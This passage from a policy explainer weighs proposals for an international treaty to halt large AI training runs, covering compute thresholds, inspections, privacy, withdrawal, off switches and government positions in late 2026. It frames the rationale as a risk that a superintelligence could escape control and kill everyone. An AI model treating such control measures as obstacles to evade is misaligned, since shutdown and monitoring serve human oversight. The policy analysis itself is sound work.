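Sastry, Heim and colleagues propose safeguards that don't depend on that forecast. They want laws to limit which controls regulators can impose, what information regulators can demand and whom the rules cover. They also suggest court review, protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors within the regulator and public reports. The draft treaty protects whistleblowers but sends disputes to the Executive Council rather than a court.

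Enforcing a halt would reduce privacy. Inspectors would see training data that might include medical or banking records, and officials would interview AI researchers and keep track of where they worked. The treaty requires supervised access and a record of who looked at what. Sastry and colleagues would go further and use technology that shows a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules.

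Scher and colleagues would exempt chips not meant for AI as well as small-scale computing. By their estimate, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips produced in 2022, so a rule limited to those chips would leave nearly all computers unaffected. But if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than one H100 within three years to keep monitoring the same abilities, and would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable and would instead ban research that reduces the computation needed, which would mean monitoring researchers rather than computers.

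**Harm to ordinary users.** The treaty would let people keep using existing AI services and would allow exemptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Controls that are too broad or out of date could still harm users. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, relaxing controls that no longer serve a purpose and tightening those that have become too loose.

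A halt could give an advantage to states that stay out of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years. The treaty would therefore deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members and expose them to Protective Actions.

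Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that this would deter most countries but not all. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. That record is good enough to slow the spread of a weapon, but a treaty on superintelligence would need a better one, because its supporters believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

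A country leaving the AI treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government that wanted to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install off switches in each other's data centres, or use chips that stop working unless several countries renew the chips' licences. Either would make withdrawal harder, but secure versions of these devices don't exist yet.

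Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would give up beneficial AI abilities, end the American lead in AI and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They consider this worth accepting to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could accept every other step in their argument and still reject the treaty.

Some valuable work could continue under the limits. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, so a similar model would need monitoring at most. Larger general-purpose models would have to stop. Sastry and colleagues recommend controls of this kind only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them. For lesser harms, fines and lawsuits can deter developers without stopping useful work in advance.

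### Where governments stand in late 2026

None of the main American, British or Chinese plans would cap training at a fixed number of operations. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

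That standard could work for a model already attacking other systems. It would almost never justify stopping a training run because of its size, since nobody can show what an unfinished model is about to do. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) said strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

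Britain wants an international agreement first. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks could one day support a halt, but the listed subjects do not include a power to order one.

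China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training. In the same month, an essay in the Communist Party journal Qiushi warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The party is willing to publish the concern behind the draft treaty, but the essay doesn't commit the government to a limit.

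In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept their treaty, so they described a gradual route that begins with a joint declaration, shared information about AI hardware and research into verification. The two governments would later notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate a ban. The disclosure and independent checks in Britain's proposal would fit early in that route.
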